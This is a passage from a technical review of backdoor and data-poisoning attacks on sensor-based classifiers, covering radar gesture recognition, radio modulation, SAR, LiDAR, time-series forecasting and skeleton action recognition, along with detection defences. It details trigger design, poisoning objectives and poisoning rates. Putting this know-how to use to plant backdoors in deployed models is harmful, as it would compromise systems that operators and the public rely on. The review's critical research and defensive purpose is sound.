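The most direct evidence on radar comes from Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*. They built a classifier that recognises hand gestures from the signals of a millimetre-wave radar (wavelength just under 4 mm). Three people each made six gestures: push, pull, left swipe, right swipe, clockwise turn and anticlockwise turn. Each person repeated every gesture 40 times at each of 12 positions, between 0.8 and 2 metres from the radar, which gave 8,640 recordings. Each recording was converted into a sequence of 32 range-angle maps, or frames. A network trained on unpoisoned data classified 99.42% of the test recordings correctly.

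The trigger is a square of thin aluminium, 5 or 10 centimetres wide, taped to the person's body. The attacker contributes recordings to the training set and knows the network's design, but has no access to the operator's computers. The attacker uses a substitute network to estimate which frames most influence the classification, and simulates echoes from a 3D model of the body to find where the square would change the network's internal features a lot but the maps only a little.

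Bi and colleagues then took recordings of one gesture, replaced eight of the 32 frames with frames recorded with the real plate, and labeled the recordings as another gesture. At test time, a person wore the plate while making the gesture, so the trigger could appear in every frame without anyone editing the recording. They collected the original training data in a dormitory hallway and carried out the attack in a classroom.

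The table shows the main comparison, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated for 96 independent recordings per gesture. The set-up implies this number, with eight recordings of each gesture at each of the 12 positions.

| Test | Attack success rate | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen frames and chosen position | 84% | 75–90% |
| Chosen frames, plate elsewhere on the body | 66% | 56–75% |
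| First eight frames, chosen position | 57% | 47–66% |
| Neither choice | 48% | 38–58% |
| Both choices, plate under clothing | 82% | 73–88% |

Choosing both the frames and the position clearly helped, but it is unclear which choice mattered more because the intervals for 66% and 57% overlap heavily. Clothing made no detectable difference, but there were too few recordings to rule out a drop of ten percentage points in the success rate. Bi and colleagues averaged their results over 30 rounds of training, which reduces the effect of chance in training but does not add test recordings. Eight repetitions at one position also resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

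The attack worked best between gestures that follow the same path in opposite directions. The success rate was above 80% for getting a push misclassified as a pull, or a left swipe as a right swipe. It was above 70% for getting a push misclassified as an anticlockwise turn, and only a little above 60% for a push as a right swipe. Many attempts that missed the intended gesture still caused an error, and the classifier was wrong in 85% to 90% of cases.

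### How much of the training data did this take?

All of these results used an injection rate of 0.4, but Bi and colleagues do not say what it is a fraction of. The training set had 6,912 recordings, 1,152 for each gesture. Forty per cent of the whole set would be 2,765 recordings, more than twice the number of pushes available to alter. The rate is therefore probably a fraction of the push recordings alone, which would mean the attack altered about 460 pushes, or 6.7% of the whole training set.

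Even on this reading, the attacker must supply more of the push recordings than any one of the three participants made. That seems inconsistent with the paper's description of an attacker who provides a small portion of the data. Attack success fell quickly at lower poisoning rates. The plate frames also came from only one recording of each gesture at each position, so the attack must have reused each one dozens of times. Unless the researchers varied the frames, an operator could find the poisoned data by looking for exact duplicates.

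The backdoor also lowered clean accuracy to about 95% in the push-to-pull attack and about 90% in the left-to-right attack, so it was not especially well hidden. The overall average doesn't show which gestures the extra errors fell on. If all the extra errors in the left-to-right attack fell on left swipes, the network would have misclassified more than half of those swipes.

### Did the network learn the plate or the room?

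The change of room makes the test more realistic, but the network could have learned to recognise the classroom, or the way one person moved there, as part of the trigger. The poisoned frames appear to come from the same classroom sessions as the triggered test recordings, while the clean training frames came from the hallway. If so, every classroom frame in the training data would have had a false label.

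The radar software removes background clutter, which should weaken this effect. The plate must also have contributed, since moving it lowered the success rate. But Bi and colleagues do not report how the backdoored network classified the same gestures in the classroom without the plate, or how a network trained without poisoned data classified gestures with it. A better experiment would record the poisoned frames in one room and test the trigger in another.

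A separate test covered distances and angles that were absent from the training data. The attack succeeded every time at seven angles between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, and failed a few times when the distance varied. These results favor the attacker, but they come from the best-trained network instead of an average one. The angles describe where the person stood. If the person turned to face the radar each time, the plate stayed roughly square to it, so the test shows little about a tilted plate.

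Bi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could leave a reflector somewhere in the room, but they did not test this, and clutter removal might filter out the signal from a stationary reflector. They also point out that a metal credit card could serve as a trigger. An ordinary visitor might carry one, and nobody has measured how often phones, keys or belt buckles would activate the backdoor by accident.

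### Amplifier distortion as a trigger

Salmi and Bogucka call their attack on modulation classifiers physical because it changes a signal before transmission instead of changing a stored data set. The attack exploits the limit on an amplifier's output. The amplifier clips any part of the signal above a threshold $A$, flattening the peaks. The attacker finds samples slightly below $A$ and raises them above it, so that the amplifier clips them too. The resulting distortion spreads across the signal's frequencies. The attacker also gives the altered samples a false label.

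In tests, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels with 5% of the symbols altered. Success stayed above 92% between −8 and 10 decibels, and accuracy on clean signals was within about two percentage points of that of a model without the backdoor. The attack worked even though the receiver tried to cancel clipping distortion, which might have removed the trigger.

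However, every part of the experiment was a simulation, including the amplifier, the channel and the noise. The way the attacker activates the backdoor is also optimistic. A second transmitter sends an estimate of the distortion, $\xi$, at the same time as someone else sends a legitimate signal $x$. In a real room or street, the receiver would get

$$y = H_1x + H_2\xi + n$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the effects of two different channels and $n$ is noise. Salmi and Bogucka use $x+\xi$ in their formula, as though both signals had followed the same path in perfect step. A real attacker would have to match the timing and frequency of a signal that another device controls.

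The result at −8 decibels is also hard to reconcile with the size of the trigger. At that ratio, the noise has about six times the signal's power. As the paper describes it, the attack raises each affected sample by at most about a tenth of the clipping threshold. Even if every sample changed by that much, the trigger would have only about 2% of the signal's power and 1/300 of the noise's. Each symbol has only 160 samples, which is too few for a network to detect such a faint change reliably. A general bias towards the target class or a stronger trigger than the paper describes could explain the 92%, but the paper reports no test to distinguish them.

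### Using explanation methods to place the trigger

*On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, March 2026) uses an explanation method to decide where in a signal to put the trigger. The method divides each signal into short windows, replaces some with windows from other signals, and records how the classifier's output changes. The attacker places the trigger in the most influential window and bases the trigger's values on typical signals of the target class. Zhao and colleagues had used a similar idea against RF fingerprinting.

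This simulation is a harder test in one respect, because it gives every symbol a random phase between 0 and 360 degrees, which should defeat the 2019 rotation trigger. A pattern of amplitudes and relative phases within a window can survive such a shift, and the new attack succeeded 80.3% of the time at 16 decibels against a convolutional network. Results were similar for two other kinds of network.

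The attack's advantage over two earlier methods was almost entirely at low signal-to-noise ratios. At −16 decibels it succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 41.4% for the better of the other two. At 16 decibels that earlier method succeeded 80.5% of the time, slightly more often than the new one. The result at −16 decibels raises the same difficulty as the amplifier trigger, but more severely. Noise at that ratio has 40 times the power of the signal, and the trigger was at least 15 decibels weaker than the signal. The trigger was therefore over a thousand times weaker than the noise, so much of the 68.7% probably has a cause other than the trigger.

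The stated poisoning rate of about 4% measures the share of samples within a signal, not the usual share of training signals that the attacker altered. The calculation uses a window of 20 samples, although the paper describes windows of 32 or 64.

Both papers report that their triggers passed the same three backdoor checks. For two of these, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, the main figures match exactly, even though the triggers and simulated signals differ. Neither paper explains the match, so these results deserve caution until someone repeats the tests.

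### The channel itself as a trigger

A difference between radio channels can serve as the trigger, without an extra pattern in the transmitted signal. *Automatic Modulation Recognition Method via Conceal-Truth-While-Showing-Fake Strategy* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this defensively, to make an eavesdropper with similar equipment misidentify a signal's modulation while the intended receiver identifies it correctly. The method poisons training labels according to channel features, so that a signal received through the eavesdropper's channel activates the backdoor and one received through the legitimate channel does not.

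With a poisoning rate of 0.4, the method misled the eavesdropper 76.28% of the time when each side had one antenna and 89.94% when each had four. More antennas create more paths between the two sides, which gives the network more differences to learn. With four antennas, the intended receiver's accuracy was 89.65%. When the poisoning rate was 0.5 and the channel estimates had phase errors of up to 15 degrees, the method misled the eavesdropper 89.21% of the time, and the intended receiver's accuracy was 87.79%.

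These figures suggest that a backdoor can depend on something more stable than one exact waveform, but the conditions are demanding. The eavesdropper has to use a model trained on the poisoned data, and the defender has to know something about the eavesdropper's channel, which is difficult if the eavesdropper never transmits. Yin and colleagues mention no transmission over the air in their abstract, so the result gives little evidence about whether the deception would last as people and vehicles move and the channels change.

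*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack* (2025) applies a related idea to a system that transmits images. Its triggers are particular kinds of fading or noise, which can occur without any action by the attacker at test time. This makes the backdoor easy to activate, but the attacker loses some control over when it activates.

### Reflectors near a SAR target

For SAR, the closest evidence comes from evasion attacks, which do not alter the recogniser's training. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated corner reflectors on and around military vehicles. A corner reflector has three metal faces at right angles and sends radar waves back towards their source over a wide range of directions, so it is much less sensitive to tilt than a flat plate. The attacker knows the recogniser but not the radar's viewing direction, so a computer searches for an arrangement of reflectors that works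 from many directions.

With four reflectors, the attack made a recogniser misclassify an average of 69.1% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The rate was 40.7% with three reflectors and 82.2% with eight. Random arrangements of four reflectors covering the same range of directions caused misclassification only 7.4% of the time.

The 7.4% figure suggests that four bright reflectors alone do not often cause errors in a recogniser that has not been poisoned. If a backdoored recogniser responded to the same arrangements 80% of the time, most of that success would come from the poisoning. A targeted attack would have an even lower baseline, because the 7.4% counts every wrong answer, not only the one the attacker wants.

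The study also shows that a reflector's appearance changes with the viewing angle. As the radar moves around the reflectors, each one brightens, fades and disappears while another comes into view. A backdoor would have to respond to all these patterns, so an attacker would probably need poisoned examples from many angles. The evasion attack also needed images from many angles. Its success rate fell to 37.0% when the search used images spaced 90 degrees apart instead of 10.

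Lemeire and colleagues model the reflectors' echoes and the imaging process in far more detail than pixel edits do, such as the bright patch in Hou and colleagues' federated-learning experiment. But they still combine a simulated reflector with an existing image of a vehicle, which leaves out some interactions, such as the vehicle blocking the radar's view of a reflector behind it. They also had to assume how bright the reflectors would be, because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on a SAR system.

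### From simulated poison to a real object

Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2026), in *MOBA*, come closer to a complete physical attack, though with LiDAR, which measures distance using laser pulses. They inserted a simulated plate into a public driving dataset and changed the labels so that detectors would shrink the box around a vehicle or miss the vehicle entirely. They then put a real plate, disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign, on the back of a car and collected about 500 recordings.

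The box-shrinking attack succeeded between 90.2% and 94.0% of the time on three LiDAR detectors, and 95.9% of the time on one that also used a camera. Earlier attacks, which the researchers adapted to use the same sign, succeeded between 34% and 50% of the time on the LiDAR detectors. The adaptation may have weakened those attacks, since one originally used a large ball on the car's roof.

The paper defines success for this attack both as the share of recordings in which the backdoor works and as the proportion by which the box shrinks, so a score of 94% could mean either. The version that makes vehicles disappear is easier to interpret. It removed 95.3% of the boxes on the only LiDAR detector for which the main results include it.

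The attack's success rate depended heavily on the plate's surface. It was 95.9% with white titanium dioxide paint, which scatters light in many directions, 78.4% with copper, and 37.3% with bare aluminium. Paper signs gave between 46% and 51%. Plain paper signs are similar to what ordinary drivers display, so the backdoor might often activate by accident. The main results do not include a detector trained without poisoned data and tested on the same cars, so some detectors may perform poorly on these recordings even without a backdoor.

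Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the attack's success to careful simulation of how the paint reflects laser light. But the attack still succeeded 91.8% of the time when random brightness values replaced the physical model. That rate matches 45 successes out of 49, and the rate with the physical model matches 47, so the difference may be only two recordings. Random variation may therefore work nearly as well as an accurate model, much as it did for photographs in 2021.

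The LiDAR experiment shows that a real object can trigger a backdoor planted by editing the training data. Bi and colleagues did not show this for radar, because their poisoned frames came from recordings of the real plate. The choice of material is unlikely to carry over to radar, since a thin coat of paint affects the radar return much less than the metal beneath it. The LiDAR measurements also largely avoid the phase effects that change an object's brightness from one SAR pass to the next.

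The table separates the real and simulated parts of each experiment.

| Study | Sensor | Trigger in the training data | Trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2021) | Camera | Edited into images | Edited into images, then printed and photographed |
| Bi and colleagues | Millimetre-wave radar | Recorded from a real plate, then spliced into other recordings | Real plate |
| Salmi and Bogucka, both papers | Radio receiver | Simulated | Simulated |
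| Lemeire and colleagues | SAR | None, because this is an evasion attack | Simulated reflectors added to measured images |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | LiDAR | Simulated plate added to measured scans | Real plate |

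## What has been shown on other sensor time series?

Researchers have also planted backdoors in models that process recordings of heartbeats, road traffic, electricity use and body movements. These recordings resemble a radar track more closely than a SAR image does, because each is a series of readings in time order, often with several measured quantities, or channels, at each step.

### How a sequence differs from an image

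A time series usually gives an attacker fewer numbers to change than an image does. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers, while a heartbeat in ECG5000, one of the UCR data sets, contains 140. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, argue that a fixed pattern is therefore easier to notice. It was also harder for networks to learn. When the researchers replaced 5% of each recording with extreme values, much like the bright corner pixels in BadNets, the attack succeeded only 43% to 62% of the time.

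Order also matters more in time series than in images. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when flipped left to right, but a recording of a push looks like a pull when played backwards. Recordings also vary in length, from 4 to 93 steps in one spoken-digit dataset, so a trigger at step 50 would not fit in the shorter ones. Software that stretches every recording to the same length would stretch the trigger as well.

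A trigger can change a few consecutive readings in one or more channels, or it can be a faint ripple running through the whole recording. The ripple is hard to see in any single reading, but all its power sits at one frequency. If the ripple has amplitude $a$ and the recording has $n$ readings with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the ripple's power at that frequency, relative to the noise there, is

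$$\frac{a^2 n}{4\sigma^2}$$

For a ripple a third as large as the noise, this ratio is about 14 with 512 readings but less than 0.6 with 20, so a ripple that works on long recordings could fail on short ones.

### A different trigger for every recording

Jiang and colleagues' own attack, TSBA, uses a second network, the generator, to make a separate trigger for each recording. Given a recording $x$, the generator $G$ produces a trigger $G(x)$ of the same length. It trains to make the classifier choose the target class $t$:

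$$\min_G \sum_{x\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+G(x)),\,t\big)$$

No value of the trigger may exceed 10% of the recording's range. The classifier then trains on clean recordings and on triggered ones with the target label, and training alternates between the two networks.

Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker. One trains the classifier and distributes it, while the other only supplies data to a victim who does the training. Both poisoned 10% of the training examples. The researchers used 13 data sets and three networks. Two networks were convolutional, and the third was an LSTM, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, as a GRU does. The table shows some results for one of the convolutional networks.

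| Data set | Clean accuracy, honest training | Attacker runs training: clean accuracy | Attacker runs training: attack success rate | Attacker supplies data: clean accuracy | Attacker supplies data: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | 94.6% | 92.7% | 100% | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| PowerCons (household electricity) | 88.2% | 84.6% | 100% | 81.7% | 79.1% |
| ArabicDigits (speech) | 99.4% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 94.2% | 77.4% |
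| UWave (hand gestures) | 93.4% | 90.4% | 98.0% | 87.3% | 72.5% |
| KickvsPunch (body motion) | 54.0% | 53.2% | 98.4% | 51.0% | 77.1% |

The attacker who ran the training succeeded every time in 19 of the 39 combinations of data set and network, and 98.2% of the time on average in the others. The attacker who only supplied data succeeded 81.6% of the time on average and lowered clean accuracy by about five percentage points. The lowest success rate was 69.4%, for the LSTM on UWave. The KickvsPunch results provide little evidence either way, because the data set has only 26 recordings and the network without a backdoor was barely more accurate than chance.

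A single generator trained on a mix of ten data sets had an attack success rate at most four percentage points lower than generators trained separately on each data set. An attacker might therefore not need to train a new generator for every kind of recording.

Jiang and colleagues do not report an important control, which is testing whether the triggers also fool an unpoisoned network. They might, because the generator is trained to fool a classifier, as in some evasion attacks. That could also explain why three backdoor defences lowered TSBA's success by less than ten percentage points, since removing a backdoor would not remove a weakness that the network would have had without poisoning.

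### Backdooring a finished model without its data

An attacker who obtains a trained model may not have its training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by making substitute data. It takes unrelated recordings, resizes them to fit the model and alters each one until the model assigns it to a chosen class. It repeats this for every class the model can output.

The attacker then retrains the model on this set, with and without the trigger. If $s$ stands for the model's raw class scores and $\theta_0$ for its original parameters, the objective is roughly

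$$\min_\theta \sum_x \Big[\lVert s_\theta(x)-s_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2+\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,t\big)\Big]$$

The first term keeps the scores for untriggered recordings unchanged, and the second trains the network to respond to the trigger. The attack on downloaded fingerprinting encoders had the same two aims. Dong and colleagues also freeze the layers that store averages from the original training data. Without that step, the attack's success rate on ECG5000 fell from 100% to 19.6% for one network.

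The experiments covered eight UCR data sets, four networks and five triggers. A fixed pattern that replaced part of the recording gave the best balance between attack success and clean accuracy. It succeeded 86.3% of the time on average, while mean clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. Three ripple triggers succeeded about 67% of the time and lowered accuracy to between 63% and 67%. Some attacks rarely succeeded. The fixed pattern worked only 10.0% of the time with one network on TwoPatterns, a simulated data set.

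Many of the apparent successes are not working backdoors. On the Earthquakes data, the reported percentages imply that 104 of the 139 test recordings belong to the target class. A network that assigned every recording to that class would have 74.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate, even without a trigger. Dong and colleagues report those two figures in 13 of their 20 Earthquakes tests. About 50 of all 160 tests show the same pattern, with 100% attack success and the clean accuracy of a network that always predicts one class.

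Nine of the 32 tests with the fixed pattern have this problem. In the other 23, the attack's success rate averages 81%, and clean accuracy falls from 83.9% to 81.2%. The method can therefore work without the original data, but not reliably. A user who checked the accuracy of each class would notice the collapsed models.

Dong and colleagues also propose a defence that picks out the examples causing the strongest responses in the network's later layers, then trains the network to unlearn them. On ECG5000, it cut average attack success from 74.9% to 15.1% with almost no loss of accuracy. On Coffee, a much smaller data set, it cut attack success from 76.9% to 29.5% but also reduced clean accuracy from 83.9% to 54.2%.

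### False forecasts instead of false classes

A forecasting model predicts the next readings from recent ones, so the attacker tries to cause a false forecast instead of a false class. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *BACKTIME* what they believe is the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several channels at once. The attacker inserts a short trigger into the training data and overwrites the readings that follow with a chosen shape, such as a rise and fall. Those later readings serve as the label, so a reviewer has no separate label to check.

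The trigger also has to work on a live feed. An attacker who edits a stored recording can look at all of it first, but one who changes incoming traffic data must choose each value before the later ones exist. BackTime therefore uses a generator that sees only earlier readings. Write $\tilde x_i$ for the recent readings in training window $i$ and $\tilde y_i$ for the ones to predict, both after poisoning. The attacker solves

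$$\min_G \sum_i \beta_i\,\lVert f_{\theta^*}(\tilde x_i)-\tilde y_i\rVert^2 \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training. The left-hand side adjusts the generator so that the trained model makes the attacker's forecast. The weight $\beta_i$ is needed because training windows overlap and may contain only part of a trigger or pattern. It is zero unless the window contains the whole trigger, and it grows with the share of the false pattern that falls in the part to predict.

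In the experiments, models used 12 past readings to predict the next 12. The stated poisoning rate was 3% of time points in 30% of the channels. That rate understates how much data was changed, because poisoning each point alters 11 readings, four for the trigger and seven with false values. If the altered stretches did not overlap, they would cover 33% of the readings in the affected channels, or about 10% of the data set.

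Lin and colleagues measure the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, because forecasting has no attack success rate. On PEMS03, which records traffic flow at 358 detectors on Californian roads, this distance was 35.6 for models trained on clean data and 17.5 for backdoored ones. Error on clean inputs rose only from 17.3 to 18.2, so the backdoored models matched the attacker's pattern about as closely as they matched real traffic on clean inputs. On weather data, the distance to the attacker's pattern fell from 94.4 to 15.5.

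The clean models' distances were measured on inputs without the trigger, so they do not show how those models would react to it. BackTime's trigger generator also did not always outperform a random trigger. With one network on a second road data set, a random trigger brought the forecast within 16.7 of the target pattern, compared with 25.9 for BackTime.

BackTime's false pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TDBA, which lets the attacker choose a separate delay for each channel. TDBA's generator receives the delays as an extra input and learns to encode them in the trigger. On the weather data, the better of TDBA's two versions came within 3.5 of the pattern on average, compared with 23.2 for BackTime. The gain was much smaller on PEMS03, 17.2 against 22.0, and on a data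 set from electricity transformers one version did slightly worse than BackTime.

The comparison favours TDBA because the test used random delays that differed between channels, while each BackTime generator assumed one delay for all of them. The delays were also short, because a seven-step pattern in a 12-step forecast can start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes for the road data. Liu and colleagues motivate the attack with delays of up to two and a half hours, which their experiments could not produce. They also acknowledge that each training run supports only one pattern and that the attack transfers poorly between domains.

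An attacker who controls the training can manipulate longer forecasts. Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *BadTime* that they manipulated forecasts of up to 720 steps, while error on clean inputs changed by less than 1% on average. They suggest that an attacker could deliver the trigger by tampering with a few sensors or falsifying their readings in transit.

### Defending a forecaster

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing backdoor defences to forecasting and found that most gave little protection. Many of these defences judge a whole training window at once, so if the attacker changes only some channels, the clean channels mask the poisoned ones. Others look for examples the network learns unusually quickly, but poisoned and clean windows soon had similar losses.

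TimeGuard, their own defence, evaluates each channel of each window separately and begins training only on the parts that two tests indicate are reliable. The first test trains a model to reconstruct earlier values from later ones, which should be harder for poisoned windows because the backdoor links the trigger to the pattern in only one direction. The second favours windows that differ from their nearest neighbours, because poisoned windows tend to resemble one another. TimeGuard then gradually adds more data, up to half of the training set.

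The table shows results against BackTime, averaged over three networks. A larger distance from the attacker's pattern means a less successful attack. PDB, the best of the older defences, needs a dataset verified to be clean, while TimeGuard does not.

| Data | Distance from pattern: no defence | PDB | TimeGuard | Clean error: no defence | PDB | TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic (PEMS03) | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 | 17.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
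| Weather | 15.9 | 56.4 | 66.5 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

TimeGuard did best on the weather data, where it roughly quadrupled the distance without raising clean error. Its lead over PDB in distance was largest on the road data. On the transformer data, it barely beat PDB and raised clean error by 14%, well above the 5% limit in the paper's abstract. TimeGuard needs to judge channels separately, since without this the distance on the road data was only 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. Training with TimeGuard took about 1.6 times as long as normal.

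Nguyen and colleagues also tried an attack in which the attacker knows about both tests and designs poisoned windows to pass them. TimeGuard's distance on the road data fell from 39.3 to 30.6, still about twice the undefended figure. This is encouraging, although an attacker with more time might find a more effective method.

The distance measures how far a forecast is from the attacker's pattern, not whether the forecast is accurate, so a defended model that produced wildly wrong forecasts whenever the trigger appeared would also score well. Against a simple random trigger on the road data, TimeGuard raised the distance from 17.8 to 104.7. Lin and colleagues' clean models, on inputs without a trigger, were only 35.6 from a similar pattern.

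### A nod or a bend as the trigger

In *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) attack classifiers that identify actions such as drinking or saluting from the positions of a person's joints over time. The trigger is a natural movement (a nod, a sideways bend or crossing the hands in front of the body) performed during another action.

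Zheng and colleagues rotate the joints and recalculate the positions of everything attached to them, because moving each joint independently would produce impossible bodies, with arms that change length. They also vary how long each movement lasts and how far it goes, because no two people bend the same way. This variation serves the same purpose as the random transformations that made printed photograph triggers more reliable.

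The tests used three networks and three public data sets. The main data set, NTU RGB+D, has 56,880 recordings of 60 actions. In the dirty-label attack, the nodding trigger succeeded 14.7% of the time on one network when 0.1% of the training data were poisoned, and 98.6% of the time when 5% were. The bending trigger needed less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, it succeeded between 82% and 88% of the time across the three networks. Accuracy on clean data hardly changed.

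In the clean-label attack, Zheng and colleagues added the movement to recordings of the target action and used small disturbances to weaken that action's own features. They calculated the disturbances with a network of a different design from the victim's, so the attack tests, outside radio, a clean-label attacker who does not know the model. With 30% of the target class altered, the attack using bending succeeded 64.8% of the time on one network. If the 60 classes are equally large, the altered recordings make up 0.5% of the whole set. With the same share of the whole set altered, the dirty-label attack succeeded 85.4% of the time on that network. Altering 90% of the target class raised the clean-label attack's success to only 77.1%. The attack using nodding did much worse on a larger data set with 120 actions, where success rose from 28.4% to 38.8% as the altered share of the class rose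 from 30% to 90%.

Zheng and colleagues then recorded people performing the triggers in front of a Kinect, a depth camera that tracks joints. With 2% of the training data poisoned and falsely labeled, bending worked as a trigger 86% to 95% of the time and crossing the hands 82% to 93%. Nodding worked 50% to 80% of the time, and never much more than 50% when only 1% of the data was poisoned. In one respect, these results are stronger evidence of a physical attack than the gesture-radar experiment, because real movements could activate a backdoor created with edited training data.

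Ordinary behaviour could also activate the backdoor, because people nod and lean all the time. The main results do not show how often such movements would cause false alarms, nor do they include a test of the triggers on a clean network. The missing test matters most for PKU-MMD, the third data set, where the target action was bowing. A nod already looks a little like a bow, which may partly explain why nodding worked best there.

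### How closely do these inputs resemble a track?

Most of the data came from real sensors, but the skeleton experiment is the only one here in which a sensor measured the trigger. In the others, researchers edited triggers into stored recordings. The table compares some of the inputs.

| Data | Where the readings come from | Steps per input | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | Heart monitor | 140 | 1 |
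| UWave | Hand-held motion sensor | 315 | 3 |
| ArabicDigits | Microphone, after processing | 4–93 | 13 |
| PEMS03 | Road detectors | 12 | 358 |
| ETTm1 | Transformer temperature and load sensors | 12 | 7 |
| NTU RGB+D | Depth camera, after processing | Varies | 75 (25 joints in three dimensions) |
| ShapeletSim | Simulation | 500 | 1 |

A radar track is often short, has several channels and may have gaps where the radar missed the object. Of the classification datasets, ArabicDigits is the closest match in length and number of channels. On it, the TSBA attacker who only supplied data succeeded 75% to 79% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by five to six percentage points, a weaker result than the attack's overall average. The skeleton data also resemble tracks in that their channels constrain one another. A skeleton's forearm must stay the same length, just as an object's recorded positions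 must agree with its recorded speed.

The effect of missing readings is a larger gap in the evidence. Jiang and colleagues do not test it, and BackTime's training method counts a trigger as present only if all its readings are. If a sensor independently lost one reading in ten, a four-reading trigger would arrive intact only 66% of the time. In the remaining cases, software that filled the gaps by interpolation would smooth away part of the trigger.

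## Can the poisoned data or the backdoored model be detected?

The attacks on radio classifiers evaded most of the defences tested against them. But papers tend to test the same few defences, and each can find only certain kinds of trigger. The defences also differ in what the defender needs access to. A defender who holds the training data can search it for altered examples, while one who bought or downloaded a finished model can examine only the model. Someone who operates the model can also check each input as it arrives. A federated defence such as NADAFD compares parameter updates instead.

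### Two groups behind one label

After a dirty-label attack, a network classifies a genuine T-72 as a T-72 because of the tank's features, but classifies a BMP-2 carrying the trigger as a T-72 because of the trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) uses this difference to find poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training example through it and records the values in the last hidden layer. For each label, the defender reduces these values to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two groups with k-means. K-means places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups stop changing. A small group that lies far from the other probably contains the poisoned examples.

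K-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore has to judge whether the groups differ enough to be suspicious. With a subtle trigger, such as a single altered pixel in a small photograph, they do not, because the poisoned and clean examples overlap. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) measured the separation with a standard score and found that many sets of clean images scored as high as sets that included triggered ones. Those networks were trained normally and had only accidental weaknesses, so they were less likely than a poisoned network to group triggered images separately.

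Correct labels on poisoned examples weaken the method's central assumption, because these clean-label examples have the target class's real features as well as the trigger. The method still detected the hidden backdoor in a modulation classifier, where the altered signals' internal representations resembled those of another class.

### Searching images for a patch

*AutoDetect* examines the training images without using the classifier. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) built it at the Dutch research organisation TNO for military object detectors, which have to find each vehicle in a photograph as well as classify it. They first checked how serious the threat was by testing one attack, a modified version of BadDet, which adds a visible patch to some training images and changes the labels of the objects in them to a target class. They used 1,456 photographs of civilian cars, military trucks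 and tanks, with trucks as the target class.

The attack worked poorly. For each poisoning rate, the table shows the highest attack success rate among nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The F1 score measures performance on clean images, accounting for both missed objects and false detections.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | Patch width | F1 on clean images | F1 without poisoning |
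|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 15 pixels | 80.1% | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 50 pixels | 71.5% | 94.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 30 pixels | 87.9% | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 10 pixels | 79.9% | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 35 pixels | 69.1% | 94.9% |

Even these figures probably overstate the patch's effect. In many cases, the detectors mistook vehicles without a patch for trucks at a similar or higher rate than vehicles with one, and patch size made no consistent difference. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors. If so, the attack mainly made the detectors less accurate, and anyone who tested them on correctly labelled images would have noticed the errors.

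AutoDetect looks for the patches with an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs, which poorly reconstructs any part of an image that is unlike its training data. AutoDetect measures the reconstruction error at every pixel, then slides a 25-by-25-pixel window across the image and averages the error inside it. The image's score is the highest of these averages. AutoDetect uses a set of images known to be clean to establish the normal range of scores, and flags an image whose score falls in the top few per cent of that range.

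This gave an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.941 on the military photographs, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two large public data sets. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The autoencoder had never been trained on military images, and setting the normal range took only 99 of them, which makes the method easy to adopt.

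It detects small patches poorly. In tests on one of the public data sets, the AUC fell to 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide, because most of the window around such a patch is ordinary image. Shrinking the window to match raised the AUC to 0.831 and 0.632, but a defender would have to guess the patch's size. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small matter much, but at a 30% poisoning rate, the most successful attacks on both of their own detectors used patches of 10 and 15 pixels. A bright square only three pixels wide, like the one Hou and colleagues used on SAR images, would be even harder to find this way. Speckle is also difficult for an autoencoder to rebuild.

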